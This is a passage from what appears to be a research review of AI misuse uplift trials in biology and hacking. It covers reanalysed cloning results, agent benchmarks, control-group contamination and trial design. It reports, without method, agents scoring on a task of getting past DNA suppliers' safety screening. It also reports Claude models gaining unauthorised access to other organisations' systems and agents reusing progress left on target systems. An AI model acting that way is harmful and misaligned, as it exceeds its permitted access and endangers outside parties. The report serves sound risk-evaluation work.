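People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task for which the researchers tested the link. Each increase of one standard deviation in uploads was associated with an odds ratio of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). Images could still help, because the interval is compatible with a moderate benefit, and people whose cells were dying had more reason to send photographs, which could hide a benefit. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for the model-testing group METR (2026) that more data would be needed to know whether image features help.

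### The record does not say whether code execution was on

The paper does not state whether the models could search the web or run code, or how often they did either. Image upload was clearly available. Document upload was probably available too, since the course covered it, but the paper does not report how many people used it.

Participants may have had code execution. By the summer of 2025, ordinary ChatGPT subscribers using o3 had web search and a tool that ran Python. If participants used the standard apps with their default settings, they had those tools too. But the trial's models lacked their normal safety classifiers, so the vendors must have made a special arrangement, and the tools may also have differed.

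The wrong sequences could have come from models that had no code tool, from models that had one but answered without it, or from models that ran a program on incomplete data because the participant had pasted in only part of a file. A table of success rates doesn't distinguish between these cases. Someone planning the next trial would respond to the first by switching the tool on, to the second by instructing the model to use it, and to the third by teaching participants to upload whole files.

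### A second look at the cloning task

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the step in cloning where participants decide which of the supplied DNA pieces to join and by what method. This step takes no manual skill. The sequences that participants had received contained everything needed to identify the right pieces, so a capable model with the full data should have been able to find them.

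Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones under the original scoring. Only 12 went on to make both DNA rings, which suggested that most people knew what to do but failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the scoring was too generous. Many participants had requested the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore used each participant's notebook to check what they had combined in their last attempt.

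| Stage reached in the AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA pieces in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made both DNA rings | 12 |

This changes the stage to which the failures are attributed. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had the wrong pieces or the wrong method and could not have succeeded however well they worked. The other 17 had a sound plan and failed later. On the original scoring, 12 of 56 people succeeded at the hands-on work, or 21%. Among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%.

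The 41% is best read as an upper estimate. People who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful or more able, so those who picked the wrong ones might have done worse at the bench even with the right plan. Judging people's choices by their last attempt adds another uncertainty, because someone who started with the right pieces, failed for a practical reason and then tried others would count as having chosen wrongly.

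As a rough estimate, if all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with the 18% of the control group who actually succeeded, so the AI arm would have finished well ahead instead of slightly behind. The true gain would probably have been smaller, for the reasons just given, but better answers on one computational step could plausibly have changed the result for the whole task.

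Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable for this step, though it rests only on the quality of the models' advice.

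### Why the AI arm did not do better

Weak models are the best-supported explanation for the cloning results. Both the original paper and the reanalysis found that the models often gave wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that most failures among participants who requested materials occurred at a step where such advice could have decided the outcome. The models may not be the only cause, because some participants presumably ignored good answers or made their own choices. The explanation also fits the cell culture results, where the models gave usable instructions and the AI arm did somewhat better.

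However, newer models are not strong at every kind of laboratory decision. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics work. (It is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench.) Each agent received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to commit to a next step, which the company then graded against the laboratory's actual decision. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The scores may be a little harsh, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one.

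In that test, single-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. An expert using the same agent might supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice usually can't. This makes the effects of poor prompts and weak models hard to separate, because a bad prompt does more damage to a model that needs a good one.

Some evidence from the trial suggests that poor prompting was a separate cause. Participants had only four hours of training, and METR notes that a trial of this kind measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. But participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The interval is wide, so a real benefit from practice is still possible. Amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, since a confused participant may send more messages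 than a competent one.

Some of the failures were due to a lack of hands-on skill. Seventeen people had a workable cloning plan and still didn't produce both rings, and fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded at virus production. The popularity of YouTube suggests that participants wanted to see techniques performed, which a text answer conveys poorly. But according to the reanalysis, lack of skill explains less of the cloning results than it first appeared to.

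Hands-on skill also involves more than one barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think a beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. More than half of the control group managed cell culture within eight weeks with no AI and no teacher, which fits the claim about routine techniques, but the trial was too short to test the claim about diagnosis.

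The remaining explanation, that participants didn't use the tools, matters most for choosing a configuration but has the least evidence. Code execution would have been well suited to picking the DNA pieces and checking the finished sequence, so if it was off, or on but unused, some of what looks like model weakness was due to configuration. It would have helped much less with cell culture. Some products now rely less on participants knowing what to ask for. OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, a life-sciences environment inside ChatGPT, has built-in sequence alignment tools (Torres, 2026, *No. 024*).

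Researchers could test this explanation with the chats they already have, without recruiting another 153 people. They could put the participants' original cloning questions to the same 2025 models, if the vendors still offer them, with code execution on and off, and with and without the full sequence files attached. If the answers improved only when the files were attached, the main problem was what participants had supplied. If they improved when the code tool was on, the trial's settings mattered. If they stayed wrong in all four conditions, the models were too weak for the step. The replay would measure only the advice, not what a novice would do with it.

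## Agents and the participant's role

A participant using a chat model has to carry out any steps it suggests themselves. An agent can do many of those steps while the participant waits. The participant still has to say what they want, supply the files and access the agent needs, approve or reject its actions, and decide whether the result is right.

Agents make some common novice mistakes less likely. For example, participants don't have to remember to paste in a whole file if the agent opens it directly. But other mistakes become harder to spot because the participant sees less of the work.

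When participants use agents, the score reflects the combined work of the person and the agent, and on a purely digital task the person may contribute almost nothing. If organisers hand out a written question and accept a file as the answer, a participant can give the question to the agent, wait, and submit whatever comes back. A trial in which 100 people do this amounts to running the agent 100 times, but costs more.

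People contribute more when they work on their own projects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. When a trial gives everyone a fully specified question, many of the planning decisions have already been made, so the trial leaves out much of what a person would normally contribute.

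### Models that outscored the people using them

Chat models can already do better alone than with a user. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, Zhang and colleagues also gave the benchmark questions directly to models. On most benchmarks with data for this comparison, the best model alone outscored the novices who had AI.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
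| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, experts with only the internet scored 0.325, which was higher than the novices with AI but lower than a model with no user. The test conditions gave the models no special advantage, since they answered from a plain prompt while the novices had ample time and several models to consult.

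Zhang and colleagues think participants used the models badly. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer helps only if the person can tell whether it is right. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right and a novice working alone gets 5%. If the novice overrides the model on 40% of questions, and chooses those questions no better than at random, the score falls from 50% to 32%.

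Novices may also have little to add to this kind of task. A multiple-choice question about laboratory technique already contains the facts of the case, and a person with a degree in English literature is unlikely to know anything relevant that the model doesn't. If so, training participants to use AI better would raise their scores to the model's but no further.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A participant who copied the best model's answers would have matched its score, so the shortfall must come from what people did, including which model they chose to use. Participants also seldom beat the best model, which suggests they had little to contribute. Trial organisers could check this by telling a random half of the AI arm to submit the model's answer unless they can identify a specific error in it. If that group's scores rose to the model's level but no higher, participants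 would be adding nothing.

The choice of model may explain much of the gap. Researchers can identify the best model after marking the answers, but participants had to guess which was best, and the most popular one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of their messages. On the pathogen test, novices with AI did about as well as the average model.

The main exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored higher than the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is thin. The novices' lead amounts to about one question out of 18, and some of the exam was online. Novices with AI also beat the average model on the Long-Form Virology task, but two of the four models refused most or all of its prompts, and each refusal counted as zero.

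Agents make it easy to hand over the whole task, so participants should lose fewer points by interfering. Their scores in the trial will then move closer to what the agent would score alone.

### What biology agents can do alone

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer tasks that combine biology with programming. Agents had a command line, Python and biology software, plus web search for two of the tasks. The researchers ran each of eight models ten times per task and compared them with biologists who worked without AI for up to five hours per task. The biologists had a PhD or equivalent experience and knew Python.

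| Task | Experts, mean score | Agents, lowest to highest mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA that join into a given sequence | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Programming a robot that handles liquids | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

The scores leave out refusals, which matter most for the safety-check task because half of the models refused it every time or nearly every time. Agents that attempted it scored lower on it than on the other tasks, probably because there is no published method to follow.

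The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Liu and colleagues note that an expert would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand, but the benchmark required experts to write a program. Expert scores also varied widely, which the averages don't show. On the design task, a model with a mean score of 0.70 ranked only at the 58th percentile, so about two in five experts did at least as well.

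The novices in Zhang's study attempted the same three tasks with chat models. On the design task, their mean score was 0.778, well above the experts' 0.33 and within the range of the agents working alone. Scoring may have differed between the studies, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with the AI contributing most of the score on a digital task. On the safety-check task, novices scored zero with or without AI.

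Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant described the set-up to the model, sent it photographs, ran its program and pasted back any error messages. The model usually fixed an error on the next attempt, and all three experiments produced correctly assembled DNA. It did worse in simulation, where it could test its own program but did not always do so thoroughly. The human assistant improved the result just by running the program and reporting what happened, which a novice could also do.

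Agents have been less reliable over longer chains of steps. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In one of its tests, agents had to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA, using web search and biology software. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name the sequences or say where to look. But they struggled to finish the design and made errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. A novice working with such an agent would have to spot one bad step in a long series of mostly correct ones, which is hard without training. The high ABC-Bench design scores, several of them from 2026 models, suggest that agents have since improved at design, though the tasks are not the same.

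An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. UK AISI found that, on a standard set of programming problems, agents built with the best outside software beat models of the same generation in a minimal set-up. The gap peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since narrowed. A trial with a home-made agent could therefore understate uplift.

### A non-expert with a coding agent

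*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a case study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black from the research organisation GovAI, shows how a person and an agent divided a real project. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to repeat earlier research on a biology model. The work took one weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760. The researchers conclude that coding agents are making one common safeguard on openly released biology models less dependable, although they judge the risk from this model to be low.

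Lukosiute chose the goal, pointed the agent to published papers, edited its plan slightly and rented the computers. The agent assembled the data, adapted existing code, and ran and monitored the job. Most of the weekend was waiting time.

Both Lukosiute and the agent made mistakes. The agent found a faulty record in the data and removed it. But Lukosiute had rented a computer with too little storage and had to start again on another one, where the agent had no memory of the earlier work. It prepared the data again without removing the faulty record, and Lukosiute didn't notice. Someone with experience of this kind of data might have checked for it. After the restart, Lukosiute told the agent to keep notes for later sessions, which requires knowledge of agents but not of biology.

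The case does not measure uplift, because nobody attempted the work without AI under the same conditions. The original research took an expert several weeks, but useful code had appeared since then. Righetti and colleagues say a more precise claim would need a control group, and acknowledge that an AI engineer is not a typical novice.

### Hacking trials

Hacking is the area that agents have changed fastest. Early trials, such as Meta's CyberSecEval 3 study in 2024, gave people a chat model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a later trial that RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and everyone attempted attacks on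 a practice system that required a chain of linked steps.

AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of the participants with AI met at least one.

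RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in mainly when a program hung.

This result makes the chat trial a poor guide to current risk, at least for this kind of exercise. It does not show how much of the change came from using agents, because the models were also newer. Giving the 2025 models the same agent software would help to separate the two effects. In at least one run, an agent also found and used progress that a different model had left on the target system. RAND's own staff ran the agents. Sperisen and colleagues say that anyone who can install Claude Code could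 now do the same, which is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but they did not test it on novices.

Evidence on people working with hacking agents is much weaker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience. The randomised penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues has a better design for studying this.

Hacking contests provide larger samples, but the teams choose whether to use AI. In a November 2025 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, about 73% of the 120 teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Sources disagree about how the advantage varies with skill. Help Net Security reports that it was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New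 Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less-skilled ones.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a later contest from the same company, in which 17 of the top 25 teams had agents but the best human team still beat the best AI team. Agents may have helped those teams do well, or strong teams may be more likely to adopt agents early.

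Contests may also become less informative about people. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study of six years of data from a hacking competition platform at Carnegie Mellon University, reports early signs that some contestants now leave agents to play unsupervised.

### When a trial with people still tells us more

If an agent completes a digital task from a simple prompt, a developer has little need for a trial with 157 volunteers to show that the task is no longer much of a barrier. Testing the agent alone is faster and cheaper, and researchers can repeat the test for each new model. However, this test is misleading when the agent fails alone but would succeed with a little help.

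For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without. Both teams had to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls, and the team with Claude took about half as long. Yet the model they used, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks by itself and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Testing the model alone would have suggested that it was no use for this work.

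Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.7, working alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with the older Claude and 361 for the team without Claude. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the prompt, and approved the agent's commands and its moves to the next task. Researchers would now learn little about people by repeating the human trial on those four tasks. The model failed the last task, steering the ball home under the program's control, as the human teams had, so a person might still make a difference there.

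People also matter when nobody has told the agent exactly where to look. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents did well on hacking tasks with a clear target and worse when the researchers gave them less direction. SC Media describes one case in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst exploited in about five minutes. The analyst was a professional, whereas a novice might also have missed the weakness or might have misdirected the agent further. Only a trial with novices can show which.

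Evaluators can easily overlook their own contribution to an agent-only test. They install the software, write a clear prompt, know what success looks like and restart the agent when it hangs. An agent-only score therefore estimates what a competent user could get from the agent, and many novices would get less. The limit of agent-only tests is more obvious in laboratory work, where a person still has to do whatever the agent can't do with a robot.

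### Timing people who run several agents

Many trials report how much faster people work with AI. Agents make this speedup difficult to measure, because a person can start one, leave it running and work on something else.

Suppose a programmer has two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. They spend 10 minutes briefing an agent on the first task, then 10 minutes briefing another agent on the second. Each agent runs for 40 minutes, and the programmer spends 10 minutes checking each result. Both tasks are done after 70 minutes.

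| Way of counting | Minutes per task | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| From starting the task to finishing it | 60 | none |
| Total time divided by two tasks | 35 | 1.7 times |
| Minutes of the programmer's attention | 20 | 3 times |

All three rows are correct, and a trial that doesn't choose between them in advance can report almost anything.

Agents can make it hard to measure how long a participant spends on a task, as METR found in its experiment on software developers. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second round began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR announced that the new data were unreliable and that it was changing the design (METR, 2026). Some developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken because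 they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

METR considered selection a bigger problem. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with these tasks. In the raw data, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

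METR is considering alternatives, including shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout. It also plans to use surveys, agent-only tests and records of ordinary work. Misuse trials already tend to use fixed tasks and assign each participant to a single condition, so they avoid the problem of participants holding tasks back. But volunteers who are used to agents may still drop out of the control group when they find they have to work without one.

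METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) timed overlapping work by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting each window in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents were running. A language model then estimated how long the same work would have taken by hand. For seven METR staff, the estimated time saving ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, partly because people use agents for optional jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

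The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. With seven people, this is only weak evidence that running agents in parallel increases the benefit. On that basis, METR suspects that trials which assign one task at a time understate uplift, and suggests letting participants work on several tasks or on one large task that they can split.

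For a misuse trial, the simplest solution is to make success by a fixed deadline the main result. Organisers can report elapsed time and the participant's active time as separate secondary results.

### What to fix before an agent trial starts

Organisers have to decide what the agent may do without the participant's approval. If participants must approve every command, novices will often approve things they don't understand, and work will stop whenever a participant steps away. If the agent acts freely, the result depends more on the agent and less on the participant. Either setting can be reasonable, but it should match the product the trial is meant to represent and be the same for everyone in the same arm of the trial.

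A closed network protects people outside the trial but removes web search and online databases, which the biology agents in UK AISI's tests relied on. Allowing access only to approved sites is a reasonable compromise. Organisers should also reset every practice system between participants, or a later agent may benefit from an earlier one's work, as happened in RAND's test.

A spending limit in effect limits how much work an agent can do. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of hacking agents, stopped each attempt at $3 and counted it as a failure if the agent had not finished. RAND's agents needed less than $20 for a whole set of challenges, while the GovAI project cost about $760 and would have ended almost at once under a $3 limit. The right limit depends on the task and on what the relevant attacker could afford.

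The time agents run outside sessions can matter even more in a long trial. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 156 hours of sessions over eight weeks, but an agent left on throughout could run for 1,344 hours. The rules should state whether agents may run overnight, how many a participant may run at once, and whether agents keep notes or memory between sessions.

Logs need to record each command and its output, the cost, the time, and every approval or correction by the participant. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a success came from the person or the agent. Organisers also need a reliable way to mark what a human typed, because METR warns that when one agent starts another, the messages between them can look like a person's.

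Finally, the trial has to protect people outside it. The page for Ilie and colleagues' robot study links to Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that involved an unpublished OpenAI model. An agent can leave the practice network even if the participant follows the rules, so the limits have to be technical: separate machines, no real passwords or payment details, blocked outgoing connections, and a staff member who can stop all agents at once. In a biology trial, the agent should be able to draft an order for materials but not send it.

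## The internet-only control when search engines contain AI

Search engines now often answer questions with text written by a language model, so participants in the control group can get AI help without visiting an AI site or meaning to. This makes it harder for organisers to decide what the control group may use. If they allow these answers, the trial compares more AI help with less, but if they block them, the control group works with a version of the internet that few people outside the trial still use.

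### Search engines that answer and models that search

Google shows two kinds of AI answer. An AI Overview is a summary that appears above the ordinary results whether or not the user wanted one. AI Mode is a separate tab. According to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), one of Google's Gemini models splits a question into many smaller searches, writes a single answer with links and accepts follow-up questions.

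Google's AI Mode is very close to a chat model with a search tool. In a trial with no blocking, a control participant could type a question into AI Mode, and someone in the AI arm could put the same question to Gemini with search switched on. Both would read an answer that a Google model had written from web pages. *The Era of Answer Engines*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, uses one term, "GenAI search", for both chatbots and summaries on results pages.

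People's habits have shifted in the same direction. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Among employed adults, the most common use was searching for information.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that many users may not realise that AI wrote the summary they are reading. A control participant could therefore read dozens of these summaries and honestly report at the end of a trial that they never used AI.

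### How often a search returns an AI answer

Estimates of the share of searches that return an AI summary differ widely, partly because AI summaries have spread and partly because researchers count different searches. Three estimates come from data on search use. Pew collected 68,879 Google searches from people who had agreed to share their browsing, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, and EMARKETER's *Google's AI summaries are ending search sessions, reducing click-through behavior* gives the share that returned a summary. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* gives a UK figure. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* reports the most recent of the three, from the analytics firm Similarweb.

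In other studies, researchers sent their own lists of queries to search engines. Besides *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, these include *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026).

| Source | Searches counted | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER, citing Pew | Volunteers' Google searches, March 2025 | 18% |
| Ofcom | UK searches, 2025 | about 30% |
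| Search Engine Roundtable, citing Similarweb | Google queries, 2026 | 43% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Researchers' list | 13.7% |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | A set of real users' queries | 51.5% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | Researchers' list of 499 English queries, on Google | 97.0% |

The wording of a query strongly affects whether a summary appears, which helps explain the gap between 13.7% and 97.0%. The study that reported 13.7% found summaries on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, which implies that only about 8% of its queries were questions.

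Trial participants ask the kind of question that Google often answers with an AI summary. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Google produced a summary for 94.6% of queries from a collection of requests for simple explanations, but for only 17.4% of shopping queries. When the researchers reduced one set of questions to keywords, the rate fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that longer queries and full sentences produce more summaries. A novice who types "why are my cells dying" would probably see a summary most of the time.

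The main uncertainty is whether Google withholds AI summaries on hazardous topics. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that summaries appeared much less often for politically sensitive queries, and the same could be true for parts of biology. Organisers can easily check by rerunning the searches from a pilot session and counting the summaries.

AI Mode is still much less common. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that it accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, but that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Mode is the feature most like the AI arm's tools, so one control participant who uses it heavily may matter more than several who glance at summaries.

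These figures don't measure how much the answers help. In Pew's data, 8% of users who got a summary clicked a link, compared with 15% of those who did not, and people were more likely to end their browsing session after a summary (26% against 16%). This may be because the summaries answered their questions, or because searches that trigger summaries differ from other searches to begin with. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* notes that the study did not establish cause, and Google disputed the results, calling Pew's set of queries unrepresentative. Even if the summaries did cause people to stop searching, some may have left with a wrong answer.

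### How two trials kept AI out

The Active Site laboratory trial relied mainly on firewalls to block known AI tools and search summaries on the Chromebooks and phones supplied by the organisers. The two arms worked in separate rooms, which made it harder to share tips or look at someone else's screen. Monitoring software recorded which sites and applications people used.

These barriers covered only the four-hour sessions. For the rest of each day, Hong and colleagues relied on rules that barred all participants from studying the tasks at home and controls from asking a model for help. They checked compliance with a survey when participants finished or left the study.

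| Control participants' answer about AI use | Number |
|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| Once | 2 |
| Occasionally, in up to a quarter of sessions | 2 |
| Often | 0 |
| No data | 7 |

Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the four people who admitted using AI, and none of their conclusions changed. They were right to do this only as an additional check, because removing those people from the main analysis could have undone the balance that random assignment created.

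The Scale AI and SecureBio trial relied more on participants' cooperation. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without an AI summary. This needs no special equipment, but participants have to remember it for every search, and it doesn't stop them from opening a chatbot in another window. The organisers could check the platform's logs to see whether controls had used the models it hosted, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out AI use elsewhere.

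They argue that cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good results. This argument is reasonable for that group, but it applies less to the coding tasks, which a different and larger group did.

In the written part, participants alternated between the two conditions, so AI could also help indirectly with control tasks. A participant could learn a concept from a model on Monday and use it in a control task on Tuesday, which no firewall can prevent. The usual solution is to keep each person in one arm throughout, but this requires more participants.

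### What blocking cannot remove

Participants who are blocked from using AI models by a firewall can still read text that a model has already written. People use AI to write blog posts, product guides and forum answers, and these pages look like any others. The Active Site trial banned participants from posting in forums, which prevented live help from strangers, but they could still read an answer that a stranger had copied from a chatbot.

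Neither trial reports how many such pages its participants read. Their effect is probably much smaller than a chat model's, because participants cannot ask a page about their own results or get a simpler explanation from it. Both arms can also read the same pages, so some of the benefit cancels out. An organiser could limit searches to pages published before chatbots became common, but that would also remove several years of ordinary scientific papers and videos.

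A blocklist also covers only known tools. Products that had no AI features keep adding them, and Hong and colleagues had to list Reddit's question-answering tool among those to block. Allowing only approved sites would solve this problem, but it would limit participants to sources the organisers chose, which might hold back a resourceful participant.

Finally, participants may start the trial with knowledge that came partly from AI, for example if they spent the previous year asking a chatbot about biology homework. Random assignment should spread such people evenly between the arms, so this does not favour either one. However, "no AI" describes only the trial period.

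### Why practitioners expect cheating

Paskov and colleagues asked people who run uplift trials about these problems. They approached 53 and interviewed 16, mostly from American universities and independent research institutes, in July and August 2025. The 16 trials discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and six were about biology. The paper reports themes without counting how many interviewees held each view. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper provides little evidence about how developers run their own unpublished trials.

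One interviewee compared uplift trials with drug trials. A patient in a control group usually can't obtain an experimental drug, but a participant in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in seconds. Paskov and colleagues conclude that although medical researchers have long dealt with control participants who obtain the treatment, their standard precautions are not enough for uplift trials.

Contamination occurs when a control participant uses AI despite the rules. Spillover occurs when the help arrives through another person, such as someone in the AI arm who explains a method over lunch. Long trials in shared workplaces are the most exposed to both. A two-hour session in a supervised room prevents most of both, but it can't represent a project that takes weeks.

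The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, network blocks, monitoring, and schedules that keep the two arms apart. They also suggested an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay. This costs almost nothing and should produce more honest answers than an ordinary survey. Participants still can't report AI use they did not notice, so the questions should cover AI summaries on search pages as well as chatbots.

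A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also raises the risk of contamination by giving controls a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues offered no bonus, which avoided giving controls that incentive but may have reduced effort in both arms. Technical barriers to cheating matter most in trials that pay for success.

### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

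A simple formula shows how much damage contamination can do. Let *p0* be the success rate without AI and *p1* the success rate in the AI arm. Suppose a share *a* of the control group gets the full effect of the AI and the rest get none. The first group succeeds at rate *p1* and the second at rate *p0*, so the control group as a whole succeeds at this rate:

(1 − a) × p0 + a × p1 = p0 + a(p1 − p0)

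Subtracting this from *p1* gives the difference that the trial measures:

(1 − a)(p1 − p0)

The measured difference therefore shrinks in proportion to the contaminated share of the control group. If the true rates are 20% without AI and 40% with it, and a quarter of the controls get the full effect of AI, the control rate rises to 20% + 0.25 × 20 points, or 25%. The difference falls from 20 points to 15, and the risk ratio from 2.0 to 1.6.

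| Share of controls with the full AI effect | Control success | AI arm success | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| 5% | 21% | 40% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |

A smaller difference is also harder to detect. If a quarter of the controls were contaminated, the trial would need nearly twice as many participants to have the same chance of finding an effect.

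The formula assumes that the AI found by the control group is as useful as the AI in the trial. It also assumes that the controls who use AI are typical, with average chances of success both with and without it. If they are the people who would gain most from AI, the control group's success rate rises further than the formula predicts, and if they would have succeeded anyway, it hardly rises. Finally, the formula assumes that these controls don't pass their help on to others, and that the AI arm performs as it would have in a trial without contamination.

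The assumption of equal usefulness is the least realistic, because a search summary helps less than a long conversation. A rough correction multiplies the share of people exposed by the fraction of the full effect that each one gets. If 40% of control participants rely on summaries and each gets a quarter of the full effect, *a* is 10%, the control rate is 22% and the ratio is 1.82. For the same reason, a figure from the surveys above, such as 43% of searches, is not an estimate of *a*.

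Under these assumptions, contamination always moves the result towards no difference and never past it, so it can hide a benefit but can't make a helpful AI look harmful. Contamination therefore doesn't explain the Active Site trial's ratio of 0.79 for the core tasks, because it would have moved the ratio closer to 1.

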